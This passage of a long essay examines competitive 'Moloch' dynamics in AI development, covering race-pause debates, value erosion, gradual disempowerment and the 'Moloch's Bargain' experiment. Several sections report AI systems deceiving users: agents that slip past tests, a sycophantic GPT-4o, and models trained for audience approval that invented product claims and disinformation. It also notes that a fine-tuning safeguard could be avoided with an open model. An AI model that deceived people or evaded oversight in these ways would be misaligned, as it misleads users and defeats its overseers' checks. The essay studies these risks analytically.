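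Checking an agreement on speed would be harder than checking earlier arms treaties. As the columnist notes, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. Amodei's own precedent, the SALT agreements, limited missiles, which satellites can count. From outside, a data centre training a model's successor looks the same as one answering users' questions. One possible yardstick is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. According to Zvi, in *AI #196*, OpenAI published figures in November on how the perplexity of its models had improved over time, and asked other companies to do the same. Comparing companies this way would require them to test on the same text and report honestly.

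On September 29 Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The voluntary accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Voluntary promises can be enough in a coordination game, but none of these measures limits how fast a company may develop AI. On the same day Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, published a piece whose title, "You can't do safety from second place", is an argument for staying in the race.

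### Should one competitor stop?

By 2026, Alexander himself was no longer relying on a gardener. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on his current blog, Astral Codex Ten, he backed a scenario that includes some of his own writing. It came from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Its central proposal is that the United States and China regulate AI together. They would pause frontier development for a couple of years, register and inspect chip factories, buyers and data centres, and eventually install software that lets either country halt the chips.

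Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* calls such a deal "trustless" because neither side could defect even if it wanted to. Racing would no longer be an option for either side. Alexander answers critics who fear a global panopticon by comparing the rules to the American system for tracking drugs such as Xanax. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* says the plan reads a bit like a fairy tale in which the world's leaders suddenly put aside politics and greed.

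In his autumn 2026 post "Against SURA", Alexander asked what to do if no such agreement comes, and argued against the advice to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". That advice would have a company that takes the danger seriously stop even if its rivals go on, its employees resign, and a country restrict AI even if others do not. Alexander calls work towards a global pause Plan A and everything else Plan C. In his preferred version of Plan C, the companies most concerned with alignment (making AI act on human values) build up as large a lead as they can. They then pause together shortly before AI becomes truly dangerous, use the time to work on safety, and release their AI just before less careful companies catch up.

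In his point-by-point reply to Alexander, Zvi agrees that Plan A is the better plan, that it will probably fail, and that many of the futures in which humanity survives come from Plan C. He calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he denies that stopping and speaking out ruins Plan C. He thinks it would if all the careful companies closed, but that a few resignations might help both plans, since a public warning from someone who gave up a job is persuasive. He also rejects the argument that doing an evil thing is justified because someone else will do it anyway, and says that building something that might kill everyone seems evil even if a person decides to do it after weighing the consequences.

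In *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), the economics blogger Nicholas Decker took Alexander's side. He argues that monitoring and delay are expensive, so only companies with a lead and some market power can afford them. This is Zvi's own argument about slack, used against him. Decker expects that if the leaders paused, the companies behind them would catch up, and all of them would then take more risks. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent of the company.

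"Racing to the Precipice" suggests instead that each team that leaves the race makes the others more careful. In its model, with complete enmity and no knowledge of capabilities, the risk of disaster is 67 per cent with three teams and 50 per cent with two, and a team with no rivals chooses full safety. However, the model assumes that all teams care equally about disaster, whereas Alexander's argument depends on some companies being much more careful than others.

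Vitalik Buterin, the early backer of MolochDAO, attacked the plan on moral grounds in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026), accusing Alexander of abandoning his own ethics. In "Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons" (2017), Alexander had recommended logical debate because it favours people who are right, while violence and rhetoric work equally well for anyone. Buterin objects that anyone can use the reasoning behind Plan C. Every company and country can call itself the good side and conclude that it must win, and the world gets worse if they all do.

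This fairly describes how a race starts, but Alexander's position has changed less than Vitalik suggests, since the gardener in *Meditations on Moloch* already had to win such a race outright.

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander repeats that his first choice is a mutual pause and his second is a pause among the careful companies. If both fail, he sees no reason for the better side to surrender. He hates war but would not ask Ukrainian soldiers to desert, and he wants nuclear disarmament but would not ask one country to give up its weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

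Pace thinks these comparisons leave out the danger from the better side's own project. He imagines a world in which firing more than 100 nuclear weapons would kill everyone. One country is secretly building enough of them to blackmail the rest, and another responds by building its own stockpile so that it can seize power before the first country does and then disarm it. He doubts that anyone should reward the second country for its plan. Ukraine's army does not risk destroying Ukraine by winning, so whether the comparison with AI holds depends on how safe the careful company's AI would be.

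Suppose a careful company's machine would cause disaster with a probability of 10 per cent and a careless company's with 50 per cent, and that the careful company has a 60 per cent chance of winning the race. The risk if it races is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 50 = 26 per cent. If it stops and the careless company carries on, the risk is 50 per cent. If a general pause carries a risk of 5 per cent, stopping is the better choice only if it has more than a 53 per cent chance of leading to one.

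One employee's resignation has a much smaller effect on both the chance of a general pause and the careful company's chance of winning. With the same figures, and assuming there would otherwise be no chance of a general pause, a resignation lowers the risk if it raises the chance of a pause by about twice as much as it lowers the careful company's chance of winning. Zvi could therefore be right about resignations even if Alexander is right about whole companies.

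Alexander thinks a really good version of Plan C has more than a 90 per cent chance of working. In an exchange that Zvi reproduces, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, calls it "extremely wild" to expect a company to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months. If the careful company's machine has a 40 per cent chance of causing disaster rather than a 10 per cent chance, racing carries a 44 per cent risk of disaster, and stopping is the better choice if it has more than about a 13 per cent chance of causing a general pause.

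## 2018 to 2026: the erosion of human values by competition

The models of an AI race describe a disaster that a developer causes by hurrying. Competition could also do permanent harm without any disaster. Even if every machine worked as its maker intended, people might find after some decades that they had lost their privacy, leisure and any real say in government, because the firms and countries that protected these things had fallen behind. Hanson and Bostrom had described such losses among uploaded minds in a distant future. From 2018 onwards, several researchers asked whether ordinary companies and governments could cause them much sooner.

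### Anything that slows a competitor down

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who founded the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, listed the erosion of values by competition among the extreme risks of AI in his 2018 research agenda. He calls this process value erosion. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2020) argues that it follows from the race to develop AI, because a developer under intense competition has a reason to give up safety, or any other value that gets in the way, for performance. He suggests that global economic competition may already be eroding privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopolies.

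He describes two processes: decision-makers may sacrifice a value under pressure, and "forms of life (countries, companies, autonomous AIs)" with bad values may multiply until nobody can dislodge them. The EA Forum's short encyclopedia entry, *Value erosion*, mentions only the second. The two processes need different remedies, as in the examples of the fish farmers and the rats. A treaty can help leaders who regret sacrificing a value, but an organisation that never held the value won't feel that regret.

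Dafoe's handbook chapter, also called *AI Governance* (2022), gives an example of this pressure. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing included the reply that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies, in case anyone proposed it. If lawmakers accept that argument, they give up a competitive market at home to win a competition abroad. But the notes are weak evidence that lawmakers faced this choice, since Zuckerberg had an obvious interest in claiming they did.

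In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Dafoe said that once one group gains an advantage, the others must adopt its methods or lose their resources to it. Japan is a good example. From the 1630s its rulers kept most foreigners out, and during the long peace that followed they let gunmaking decline. American warships arrived in 1853 and forced the country to open its ports. Within 25 years Japan had railways and a conscript army, and the samurai had lost their stipends and the right to wear swords. Before then, though, the ocean and a lack of interested rivals had given the old order more than two centuries of slack.

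The common objection to Dafoe is that people have become richer and freer over centuries of advancing technology and competition. He answers that life did not obviously improve after farming began, and that the improvement since the Industrial Revolution may have a special cause. Factories needed workers, and later industries needed educated workers who could move and think freely, so countries that treated their people well also became stronger. If AI replaces more labour than it assists, countries will have less of this reason to treat people well. Dafoe does not claim to know how fast this would happen. A slow loss is easier to notice and correct than a sudden one, but it may never alarm people enough to make them act.

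### Production that outlives its purpose

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, turned the idea into a story in a 2021 post titled "What Multipolar Failure Looks Like". In his main story, companies use AI to automate management and then everything else. Automated companies do business with one another faster than any human director can follow, and companies that keep people in charge fall behind. Prices drop and products improve, so most people are pleased at first. By the time people understand that the companies are pursuing production for its own sake, they depend on the companies for their basic needs and cannot shut them down. The machines gradually use up farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air, which people need but machines do not.

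No machine in the story rebels, and removing any one of them would not change the outcome. If an automated manager refused a contract because the work would pollute a river, a competitor's manager would take it. Critch called this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that produces much the same result regardless of who carries out the steps. He concluded that researchers should study how whole industries behave as well as whether each AI system obeys its owner.

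Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that the story depends on systems that fail their owners. Shareholders want to stay alive, and a manager that served them would warn them of the danger and help them respond. This reply is strong against the story's ending, because no owner gains from extinction, but weaker against smaller losses. An honest adviser could tell each of Hardin's herders what another cow would do to the pasture, and each would still add the cow. The advisers could also help the herders reach an agreement, so the outcome would depend on whether agreements became easier to make as fast as the damage became easier to do.

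### Do AI models meet the conditions for selection?

Critch's companies are human creations that happen to develop badly. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, makes the bolder claim in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that evolution itself will shape AI systems and will tend to make them selfish. He relies on the three conditions for selection as the biologist Richard Lewontin stated them in 1970: variation, retention (later individuals resemble earlier ones) and differential fitness (some kinds spread more than others).

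AI systems vary, as natural selection requires, though less than animals do. Hendrycks expects many different agents because an army, an advertiser and a student want different things. But so far a handful of companies make the leading models, and each serves identical copies to millions of people. Most of the variety comes from what customers add, such as instructions, extra training and access to tools. A fault in the original model, or a repair to it, therefore reaches all the copies.

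Retention is easy to establish. Developers can copy a model perfectly, and even when they train a new one from scratch, they reuse data, code and methods. But they can also deliberately change a trait between versions, which animal parents cannot do. This change belongs to the last term of Price's equation and can cancel the effect of selection. Suppose 10 per cent of AI agents mislead their users, and customers copy these agents 20 per cent more often than the others because they seem more helpful. The share of misleading agents rises to 0.12/1.02 = 11.8 per cent in the next generation and reaches half after about 12 generations. If developers find and repair 15 per cent of the misleading agents in the first generation, the share stays at 10 per cent. If they repair 20 per cent in every generation, it falls.

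Hendrycks gives two reasons to doubt that they will keep this up. Repairs take time and money, which competitors may save by skipping them. Tests also miss some kinds of deception more often than others. If a test catches nearly all the clumsy deceivers but only 5 per cent of the skilful ones, the skilful ones still multiply by 1.2 × 0.95 = 1.14 while honest agents only replace themselves, so the population shifts towards skilful deceivers.

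The condition of differential fitness holds, because companies improve popular products and withdraw unpopular ones. Whether this favours bad traits depends on what users can see. Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology, but the example partly counts against his argument. Internet Explorer had a reputation for being slow, unstable and insecure, and people left it for Chrome, so selection favoured safety. Users are less likely to notice a chatbot's flattery than a browser's crashes. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that praised almost anything users wrote, partly because its training had given weight to their thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI withdrew that version within days. In August it replaced GPT-4o altogether, but so many users protested that it brought the model back for paying customers. Users' affection kept the model available for another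 half a year, which fits Hendrycks's prediction that systems people are reluctant to switch off will last longer. But OpenAI still retired it from ChatGPT the following February, which shows that a company can switch such systems off despite users' attachment.

A population can meet the three conditions without becoming selfish. Dogs meet them, and breeders have made dogs friendlier than wolves by choosing friendly ones. Hendrycks accepts that evolution sometimes produces cooperation but thinks the usual causes of it will not protect people from AI. Under Hamilton's rule, for example, a machine has no reason to help humans, because they are not its relatives. He also expects humans to stop doing the selecting as AI systems take over the design of their successors. Until then, the greatest danger comes from customers who choose badly. He imagines companies that replace the rule "don't break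 the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". An agent with the looser rule has more options, so it earns more where there are few inspectors.

His definition of selfishness makes the conclusion look stronger than it is. It covers any behaviour that helps an AI spread at people's expense, intentional or not. He says an AI that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless is often selfish in this sense, but the same reasoning would apply to a power loom. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also counts AIs as selfish if they help people build cleverer but less understandable successors. Selection may well favour both kinds of behaviour, but neither implies that the system will deceive anyone or seize power.

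Hendrycks is more persuasive about the values that competition has already eroded. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that its makers could read. Later systems taught themselves, played far better, and were much harder to understand. Researchers valued being able to explain what their programs did, but most gave that up because programs that nobody could explain worked better.

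### Institutions that need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors give two reasons why economies and governments serve people. People steer these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The institutions also depend on people's work, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to work. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence does more than voting or boycotts to keep institutions serving people, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

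Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with coffee. Someone in a rich country can buy a cup whenever she likes because she has money to pay the thousands of farmers, drivers and baristas who supply it, and she usually has money because she can do useful work herself. Alexander had argued in 2014 that a plantation with robots no longer has to satisfy its workers, and that people without wages make poor customers. Kulveit and colleagues extend this reasoning to governments and culture, and argue that people would lose their influence over these and the economy together.

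In the inequality c − b ≤ m + f, the loss of that influence lowers both b, what customers pay back for keeping a value, and f, the penalty for dropping it. The coffee plantation with decent wages was 1 point behind its rivals and could survive being 2 behind. If people have half as much to spend and half as much influence over the law, b falls from 3 to 1.5 and f from 4 to 2, which puts the plantation 4.5 points behind. Either change alone would also be enough to close it, since the fall in b would put it 2.5 points behind and the fall in f would put it 3 behind.

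A government depends on its people for taxes and soldiers. Suppose a year of schooling costs the state 10 and raises a pupil's lifetime earnings by 30, of which the state takes 40 per cent. The state gets back 12, so even a ruler who cares only about revenue will build schools. If AI does most skilled work and a year of school adds only 10 to earnings, the state gets back only 4, and schools then depend on voters or on the ruler's kindness.

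Oil states come closest to a test of this, because their governments can fund themselves from oil instead of taxing their citizens' work. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth tends to make countries less democratic. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a longer period and found no such effect. Norway was already a democracy when it struck oil in 1969 and has remained one. Kuwait and Qatar are not democracies, but most of their citizens live comfortably. Pensioners are another reason for doubt. Few of them work, yet pensions are among the largest budget items in most rich countries, because pensioners vote and younger people expect to grow old. But all these governments still need somebody's labour, if only that of foreign workers, soldiers and police.

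Culture is the hardest of the three to assess. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas as spreading from mind to mind, sometimes harming the people who hold them. An ideology that ruined its believers used to disappear with them, which limited the damage. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas could keep such an ideology going without any believers. They cite an early case, "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users shared the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the texts ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models can now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. The character has done little harm, but it spread from one model to another without anyone copying the first model.

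People would not necessarily become poorer in this future. If nearly all income were human at the start, and human income then doubled while the whole economy grew a hundredfold, people would be twice as rich but receive only about 2 per cent of all income. Machines and their owners could outbid them for land and energy, and most production would serve purposes that people had not chosen. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and distinguish it from absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer afford what they need to live. Early wage gains would be weak evidence that people will stay well off. In a model that they include, wages rise for a while as automation makes the remaining workers more productive, then collapse before the last tasks are automated.

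The paper argues that people would let this happen because each protection depends on the others. Voters could tax the machines, but companies that no longer need workers can spend their growing profits on lobbying and on shaping opinion. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose power. This assumption is a real weakness, because tens of millions of unemployed voters would have strong reason to interrupt that progress, and they would lose their wages some time before they lost their votes. The scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe requires people either to lose their votes soon after their wages, or to lose their wages so comfortably that nobody minds.

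### Shoppers from Oz

Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University tested what happens to language models when they learn from audiences that can't tell when a seller is lying, and so can't restrain the seller. Their 2025 paper, *Moloch's Bargain*, takes its name from Alexander's essay and defines the term as competitive success that comes with a loss of alignment.

They used two small models that anyone can download, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the sales task, a model wrote a pitch for an electronic product from its Amazon description. In the election task, it turned a real candidate's biography into a short campaign speech, and in the social media task, it turned a news article into a post. They instructed the model to be persuasive but stay true to the source. Each task had 1,024 sources for training and another 1,024 for testing.

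Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 characters, drawn from a collection of short biographies that includes Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two messages, wrote down what it thought of them and chose one. El and Zou then trained the models in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trains a model to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it, and discards the losing message. Text feedback also trains the model to predict what each member of the audience thought. Both methods are selection in Hendrycks's sense, with the audience deciding what survives.

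Each trained model then competed against its untrained version. A gain of 6 points means the trained model won 56 per cent of the contests instead of 50. A third model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for harmful content. Where the table has two figures, the first is for rejection fine-tuning and the second is for text feedback.

| Task and model | Gain in points | Harm | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
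| Sales, Qwen | 0.1 / 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.4% / 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 6.3 / 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.4% / 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 2.4 / 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.0% / 7.2% |
| | | Populism | 26.7% | 30.0% / 29.9% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.2 / 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% / 6.4% |
| | | Populism | 23.0% | 24.5% / 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | 5.4 / 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.0% / 4.8% |
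| | | Unsafe encouragement | 1.6% | 1.7% / 1.9% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.8 / 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 6.6% / 5.5% |
| | | Unsafe encouragement | 1.0% | 1.2% / 1.4% |

Harm increased in nine of the ten rows. In one example, the trained model promoted a watch case by praising its soft silicone, which the product description never mentioned. In another, it changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The exception is Llama on social media, which became more popular and more accurate.

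The paper's summary makes the results look stronger than they are by combining figures from different trained models. It pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales, from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, from Llama after text feedback. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation and populism. Only the social media figures, a gain of 7.5 points with 188.6 per cent more disinformation, come from a single trained model.

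Some of the increases are also very small. The 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more pitches in a thousand. El and Zou ran the check three times, and in two runs it flagged the same share of Llama's pitches before and after training. The largest relative rise in misrepresentation, 57 per cent, occurred in the model that gained almost no sales, so it can hardly have been a side effect of selling more. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and place of residence, the gains remained, as did the rise in populism and misrepresentation. Disinformation in elections did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

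The labels are also broad. "Disinformation" here means any number missing from the source, and "populism" means phrases such as "take back" or "fight for the people", which many honest politicians use.

El and Zou tested one result on 38 people, who chose between pairs of sales pitches, one written by Llama after text feedback and one by the untrained model. The participants chose the trained model's pitch 520 times out of 925, or 56.2 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as the simulation had predicted. This is good evidence that a simulated audience can teach a model to appeal to real people. It does not show that people liked the false claims, since nobody checked whether the dishonest pitches did better than the honest ones. The participants were also not spending their own money.

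Dorothy read two pitches for the watch case, but neither she nor any other simulated shopper ever received it. Real customers return goods, write reviews and sometimes sue. Dorothy also never saw the original description, so honesty could help a seller only by accident. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish invented claims. Their experiment is most informative about markets in which buyers rarely learn the truth, such as political advertising, and perhaps about future markets in which AI systems buy from written descriptions. OpenAI's safeguards blocked their attempt to train GPT-4o-mini on election speeches through the company's service, but did not block training for sales or social media. A campaign could avoid the restriction by downloading Llama instead.

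### Competition for people, and help with agreements

Competition has also spread many of the values that people fear it will destroy. When Louis XIV outlawed Protestant worship in France in 1685, the ruler of Brandenburg-Prussia offered the refugees land, tax relief and freedom of religion, and about 20,000 came. He shared their faith, but he also wanted their skills. Much of Europe's religious tolerance began this way, with rulers who needed weavers and merchants. Dafoe and Kulveit would reply that this worked because the weavers had something to offer. The example supports optimism while states compete for people, but it is weak evidence of what happens when they compete for chips and electricity.

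MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, offer a reason for hope that does not depend on human labour. They expect AI to bring "tools for unprecedented levels of coordination, cooperation, and competent governance", and want people to start building them now. Such tools could find bargains that human negotiators miss, or help each side judge what the other is likely to do. They could help with many of the traps in Alexander's essay, most of which persist because agreement is difficult, but cartels and lobbyists can use the tools as readily as voters can.

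Timing is the larger difficulty. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, without people thinking or institutions working any faster. They compare this to living through the last hundred years awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. A reform that takes twenty years, as the end of footbinding did in one Chinese county, would then have to keep up with two centuries' worth of new technology. They list new competitive pressures among the problems such a decade would bring, and warn against leaving everything to a future superintelligence, because some problems will arrive before it does.

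### Growing first and living later

*Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* starts roughly from the assumption that people have solved these problems, so AI systems do what their owners want and nobody needs to work. Joe Carlsmith separates the question of whether humans can compete with machines from whether good values can compete with bad ones. A person who owns a thousand loyal machines can compete with other machines. But if she uses some of them to make music and prevent suffering, while her neighbour uses all of his to build more machines, he will eventually own nearly everything.

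The best reply is that someone with good values can compete first and act on those values later. Carl Shulman made this argument about space in a 2012 blog post, "Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading". A civilisation that wants happy lives can settle the galaxy as fast as one that wants only to grow, and fill it with happy lives afterwards. Christiano generalised the idea in 2019 as the "strategy-stealing assumption". Someone with better aims and equal resources can copy whatever plan a ruthless competitor uses to gain influence, and so keep her share of it.

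Suppose the neighbour's wealth grows by 5 per cent a year. If she spends one percentage point of that growth on music, hers grows by 4 per cent. Starting level with him, she has 38 per cent of his wealth after a century and less than 1 per cent after five centuries. If she reinvests everything, she stays level and can spend half of all the wealth on music when the expansion ends. In the same way, Bostrom's uploads could postpone dancing without losing ground to their competitors.

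Patience is also risky, and Christiano listed many ways the assumption could fail. Some strategies are themselves objectionable. If terror wins wars, a decent person who copies it gives up the value she was trying to protect. Unlike machines, people also need air, food and a tolerable life while they wait. The purpose of the growth must survive the delay too. If each generation has a 5 per cent chance of forgetting it, the chance that it lasts for 20 generations, or about five centuries, is only 36 per cent.

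The expansion must also end at a point where it is safe to stop. Alexander's rats could not forage now and paint later, because the island was already full and any rat that stopped to paint would have starved, whenever it did so. In space, the safety of stopping depends on whether settlers can hold what they have taken. One reader of Carlsmith's talk on the Effective Altruism Forum estimated that doing nothing about "locusts", agents that want only to grow, would lose about 20 per cent of the future's expected value, but thought that serious precautions would be necessary if attack turned out to be easier than defence. In that case, a civilisation that had finished growing and turned to music would still have to match its neighbours' spending on weapons.

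## What the personification adds and what it hides

Dafoe, Kulveit and Carlsmith explain, without invoking a god, how competition might wear down human values. The argument therefore works without Moloch, and anything the figure adds is its effect on how people think and feel.

Alexander explains why he personifies the system by retelling a scene from the *Principia Discordia*, the main scripture of Discordianism. A man complains to a goddess that people everywhere are hurting one another, and she asks what is wrong with that if it is what they want. When he says that everybody hates it, she tells him that they should stop. Her advice is sensible but useless, and Alexander uses it to ask who keeps the system going if everyone hates it. Ginsberg's answer is "Moloch". Alexander says that nobody literally believes this, but that picturing the system as an agent makes it obvious how little it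 resembles one.

The personification is meant to work rather like a proof by contradiction. People who see a pattern of harm look for someone who wants it, so Alexander gives them a culprit and lets them try to deal with him. A tyrant might take a bribe, lose his nerve or die. But the lake with the thousand fish farms has nobody to bribe, and if Steve had died before disconnecting his filter, another farmer would have had the same reason to disconnect. A reader who can't find the culprit has to look at what each farmer gains, which explains the harm.

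The essay is inconsistent about whether Moloch has a mind. Alexander writes that competition and optimization are "blind idiotic processes and they fully intend to deny us even ...", which calls them mindless and then gives them an intention. By the last page, Moloch wants people dead and offers them bargains. Much of this is a joke, but the essay portrays Moloch as a god far more often than it warns readers not to take him literally.

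### What readers say they gained

The personification gives many cases one short name, Moloch. "Coordination failure" and "race to the bottom" already existed, but few people get excited about them, and each reminds most readers of only one or two examples. Someone who learned about Moloch through missile budgets may recognise the same pattern in the use of photo filters.

The name Moloch also gives people something to blame besides each other. One admirer wrote that so much of what is wrong with the world is "the fault of no one", and that having one name for it had changed how they saw the world. Unlike most common enemies, Moloch is not a group of people, so an engineer at an AI company and a campaigner at its gates can both hate it without hating each other. The name also gives people something to do together, as it did for the members of MolochDAO.

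These reports come from people who liked the essay enough to write about it. Readers who were unmoved by it have mostly said nothing, so nobody knows how common such effects are.

### Cactuses, ants and unity of purpose

Biologists often describe mindless things as agents. They may say that a cactus grows spines to stop animals from eating it, or that worker honeybees eat one another's eggs because they want the queen's offspring instead. *Agential thinking* (Veit 2021) defines this habit as modelling something as "making a choice in order to achieve a goal".

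The biologist Andy Gardner (2019) defends personification, arguing that people are so good at reasoning about agents that biologists notice more when they think this way than when they think only about gene frequencies. Results from a well-known puzzle give him some support. In 1982 the psychologists Richard Griggs and James Cox asked students which of four cards they should turn over to test an abstract rule about letters and numbers, and almost none got it right. About three-quarters solved a puzzle with the same logic when the task was to catch under-age drinkers.

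The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith calls such thinking "something of a trap", because once people picture little agents with agendas they find it hard to stop. His colleague Daniel Dennett replied that he had looked through Godfrey-Smith's book for biologists misled in this way and found none. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) describes a case that comes close. *Portia* spiders take long detours to reach their prey, even when they lose sight of it on the way. They appear to plan the route, but experiments showed that they follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of view, which researchers would have missed if they had settled for the planning explanation.

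*Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), by the philosopher Samir Okasha, sets out when it is legitimate to talk of agents. Wilson's review of the book picks out two conclusions, the first of which concerns what people describe as an agent. It is usually harmless to say that a swallow flies south to escape the cold, because the swallow is a product of natural selection and its traits do serve its survival, but saying that natural selection wanted something often leads to confusion.

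Okasha also requires "unity of purpose", meaning that an organism's traits must have evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, its own fitness. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke fails this test. Every evening it climbs a blade of grass and clamps its jaws to the tip, where a sheep may eat it, and the fluke needs a sheep to complete its life cycle. The ant's foraging serves the ant and its climbing serves the fluke, so a biologist who treats it as one agent will not understand what it does. Wilson objects that unity comes in degrees. People also have conflicting aims, and we still consider them agents. So the condition does not always give a clear answer, but it still separates a healthy ant from an infected one.

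Moloch does badly on both counts. He is a name for the process of competition, not for anything it has produced. His supposed aims also conflict. He wants governments to cut taxes when they compete for companies, and to spend more on missiles when they are in an arms race. A defender could say that Moloch has one underlying aim, that people give up whatever they can to win. But that only restates what competition is, and it predicts nothing until someone specifies the prize.

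The figure does better within a single trap. In 1996 the game theorists Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley studied what they called potential games. A game has a potential if it is possible to give every outcome a number such that, whenever one player changes their choice, the number changes by exactly what that player gains or loses. For the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, these numbers work:

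| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 0 | 2 |
| A defects | 2 | 3 |

The first player to defect gains 2, and the other then gains 1 by defecting too. These gains raise the potential from 0 to 3, as if a single agent were steering the players to maximise it, while their combined payoff falls from 6 to 2. At the lake, the potential is $299 times the number of polluting farms, so someone who imagined a god that wanted only pollution would correctly predict the farmers' behaviour.

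If the farmers agree on an enforced fine of $400 a month for polluting, disconnecting a filter loses a farmer $101, and such a god then wants clean water. For the two workshops, the potential is 0 when both use metric, −4 when they differ and −2 when both use inches. The god would prefer metric, yet the workshops stay stuck with inches because neither will switch alone. Some games have no potential. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ, so the players can cycle through the four outcomes forever, with each move benefiting the player who makes it. A potential would have to rise with every move, which is impossible because the moves lead back to the starting outcome.

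A game with a potential function resembles Alexander's river at least as much as his god. When a player changes strategy for their own gain, the potential rises, much as water loses height when it flows. The players behave as if they shared the goal of raising the potential, just as water behaves as if it wanted to reach the sea.

### What the name leaves out

The essay's traps include prisoner's dilemmas, coordination games and plain selection, and when all of them share one name, people are tempted to propose a cure before working out which kind they face. Near the end Alexander writes "Cthulhu, Gnon, Moloch, call them what you will", as if the differences hardly mattered. In his defence, "cancer" also covers many diseases with different treatments, and patients are better off having the word because they know to see a doctor, but the doctor still takes a biopsy to find out which disease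 it is.

Other rationalists have refined the diagnosis by adding gods. The list kept by niplav includes Cthulhu, a label taken from the blogger ozymandias271, for ideas that spread because they are catchy, whether or not they are true. It also includes Nggwal, a spirit from Papua New Guinea whose secret men's cult united even hostile communities in displays of power. The writer William Buckner uses Nggwal to represent the ways men cooperate to do extreme and destructive things. This fills a gap, since Moloch covers only the harm people do when they fail to cooperate.

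A critic of the essay, insurrealist, explores the same gap further in *Rat King 1518*, using the example of leafcutter ants. The ants grow a fungus on chewed leaves, carry it to new nests and protect it from moulds with antibiotics. Most biologists call this a partnership. The biologist Thomas Friedrich suspects that only the ants benefit, because the fungus shows little sign of reproducing sexually and never spreads without them. He calls this "wise exploitation". Whether or not he is right about the fungus, a human society could be productive and stable, and have no Moloch-like failure of coordination to fix, while most of its members were worse off than they could be.

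### Who had a choice?

In a passage about sweatshops and plantations, Alexander says that Moloch sets business practices and that "no one else has any choice in the matter". This is true of an owner who would go bankrupt if she raised wages by a penny. An owner with some slack has a choice, so Moloch is a poor excuse for her. Alexander grants in the same passage that capitalists are sometimes just greedy, but the sentence about having no choice is much easier to quote in defense of these practices.

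Companies also help write the rules they compete under. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a 2024 campaign against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to test powerful AI models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In August 2025 the same firm and Greg Brockman of OpenAI launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million for candidates who support the industry. A law that binds every developer is the standard way out of a prisoner's dilemma, so a company that pays to defeat such a law cannot also claim that the dilemma left it no choice.

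The company could reply that this law was a bad one, or that it would not have bound foreign rivals. Those are legitimate arguments, and the company is answerable for them as usual. The figure of Moloch is most useful when people blame an executive whose successor would do the same. An executive deserves some blame if a decent person in the job would have acted differently. Otherwise, replacing the executive will change little and the rules need attention. Even then, pressure does not excuse everything. English law, for example, does not accept threats as a defence to murder.

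### One enemy, one victor

"Only another god can kill Moloch," Alexander writes, and within his story this is hard to dispute, because a single enemy seems to call for a single champion. In his example of fish farms polluting a lake, though, the problem called for a contract and a fine.

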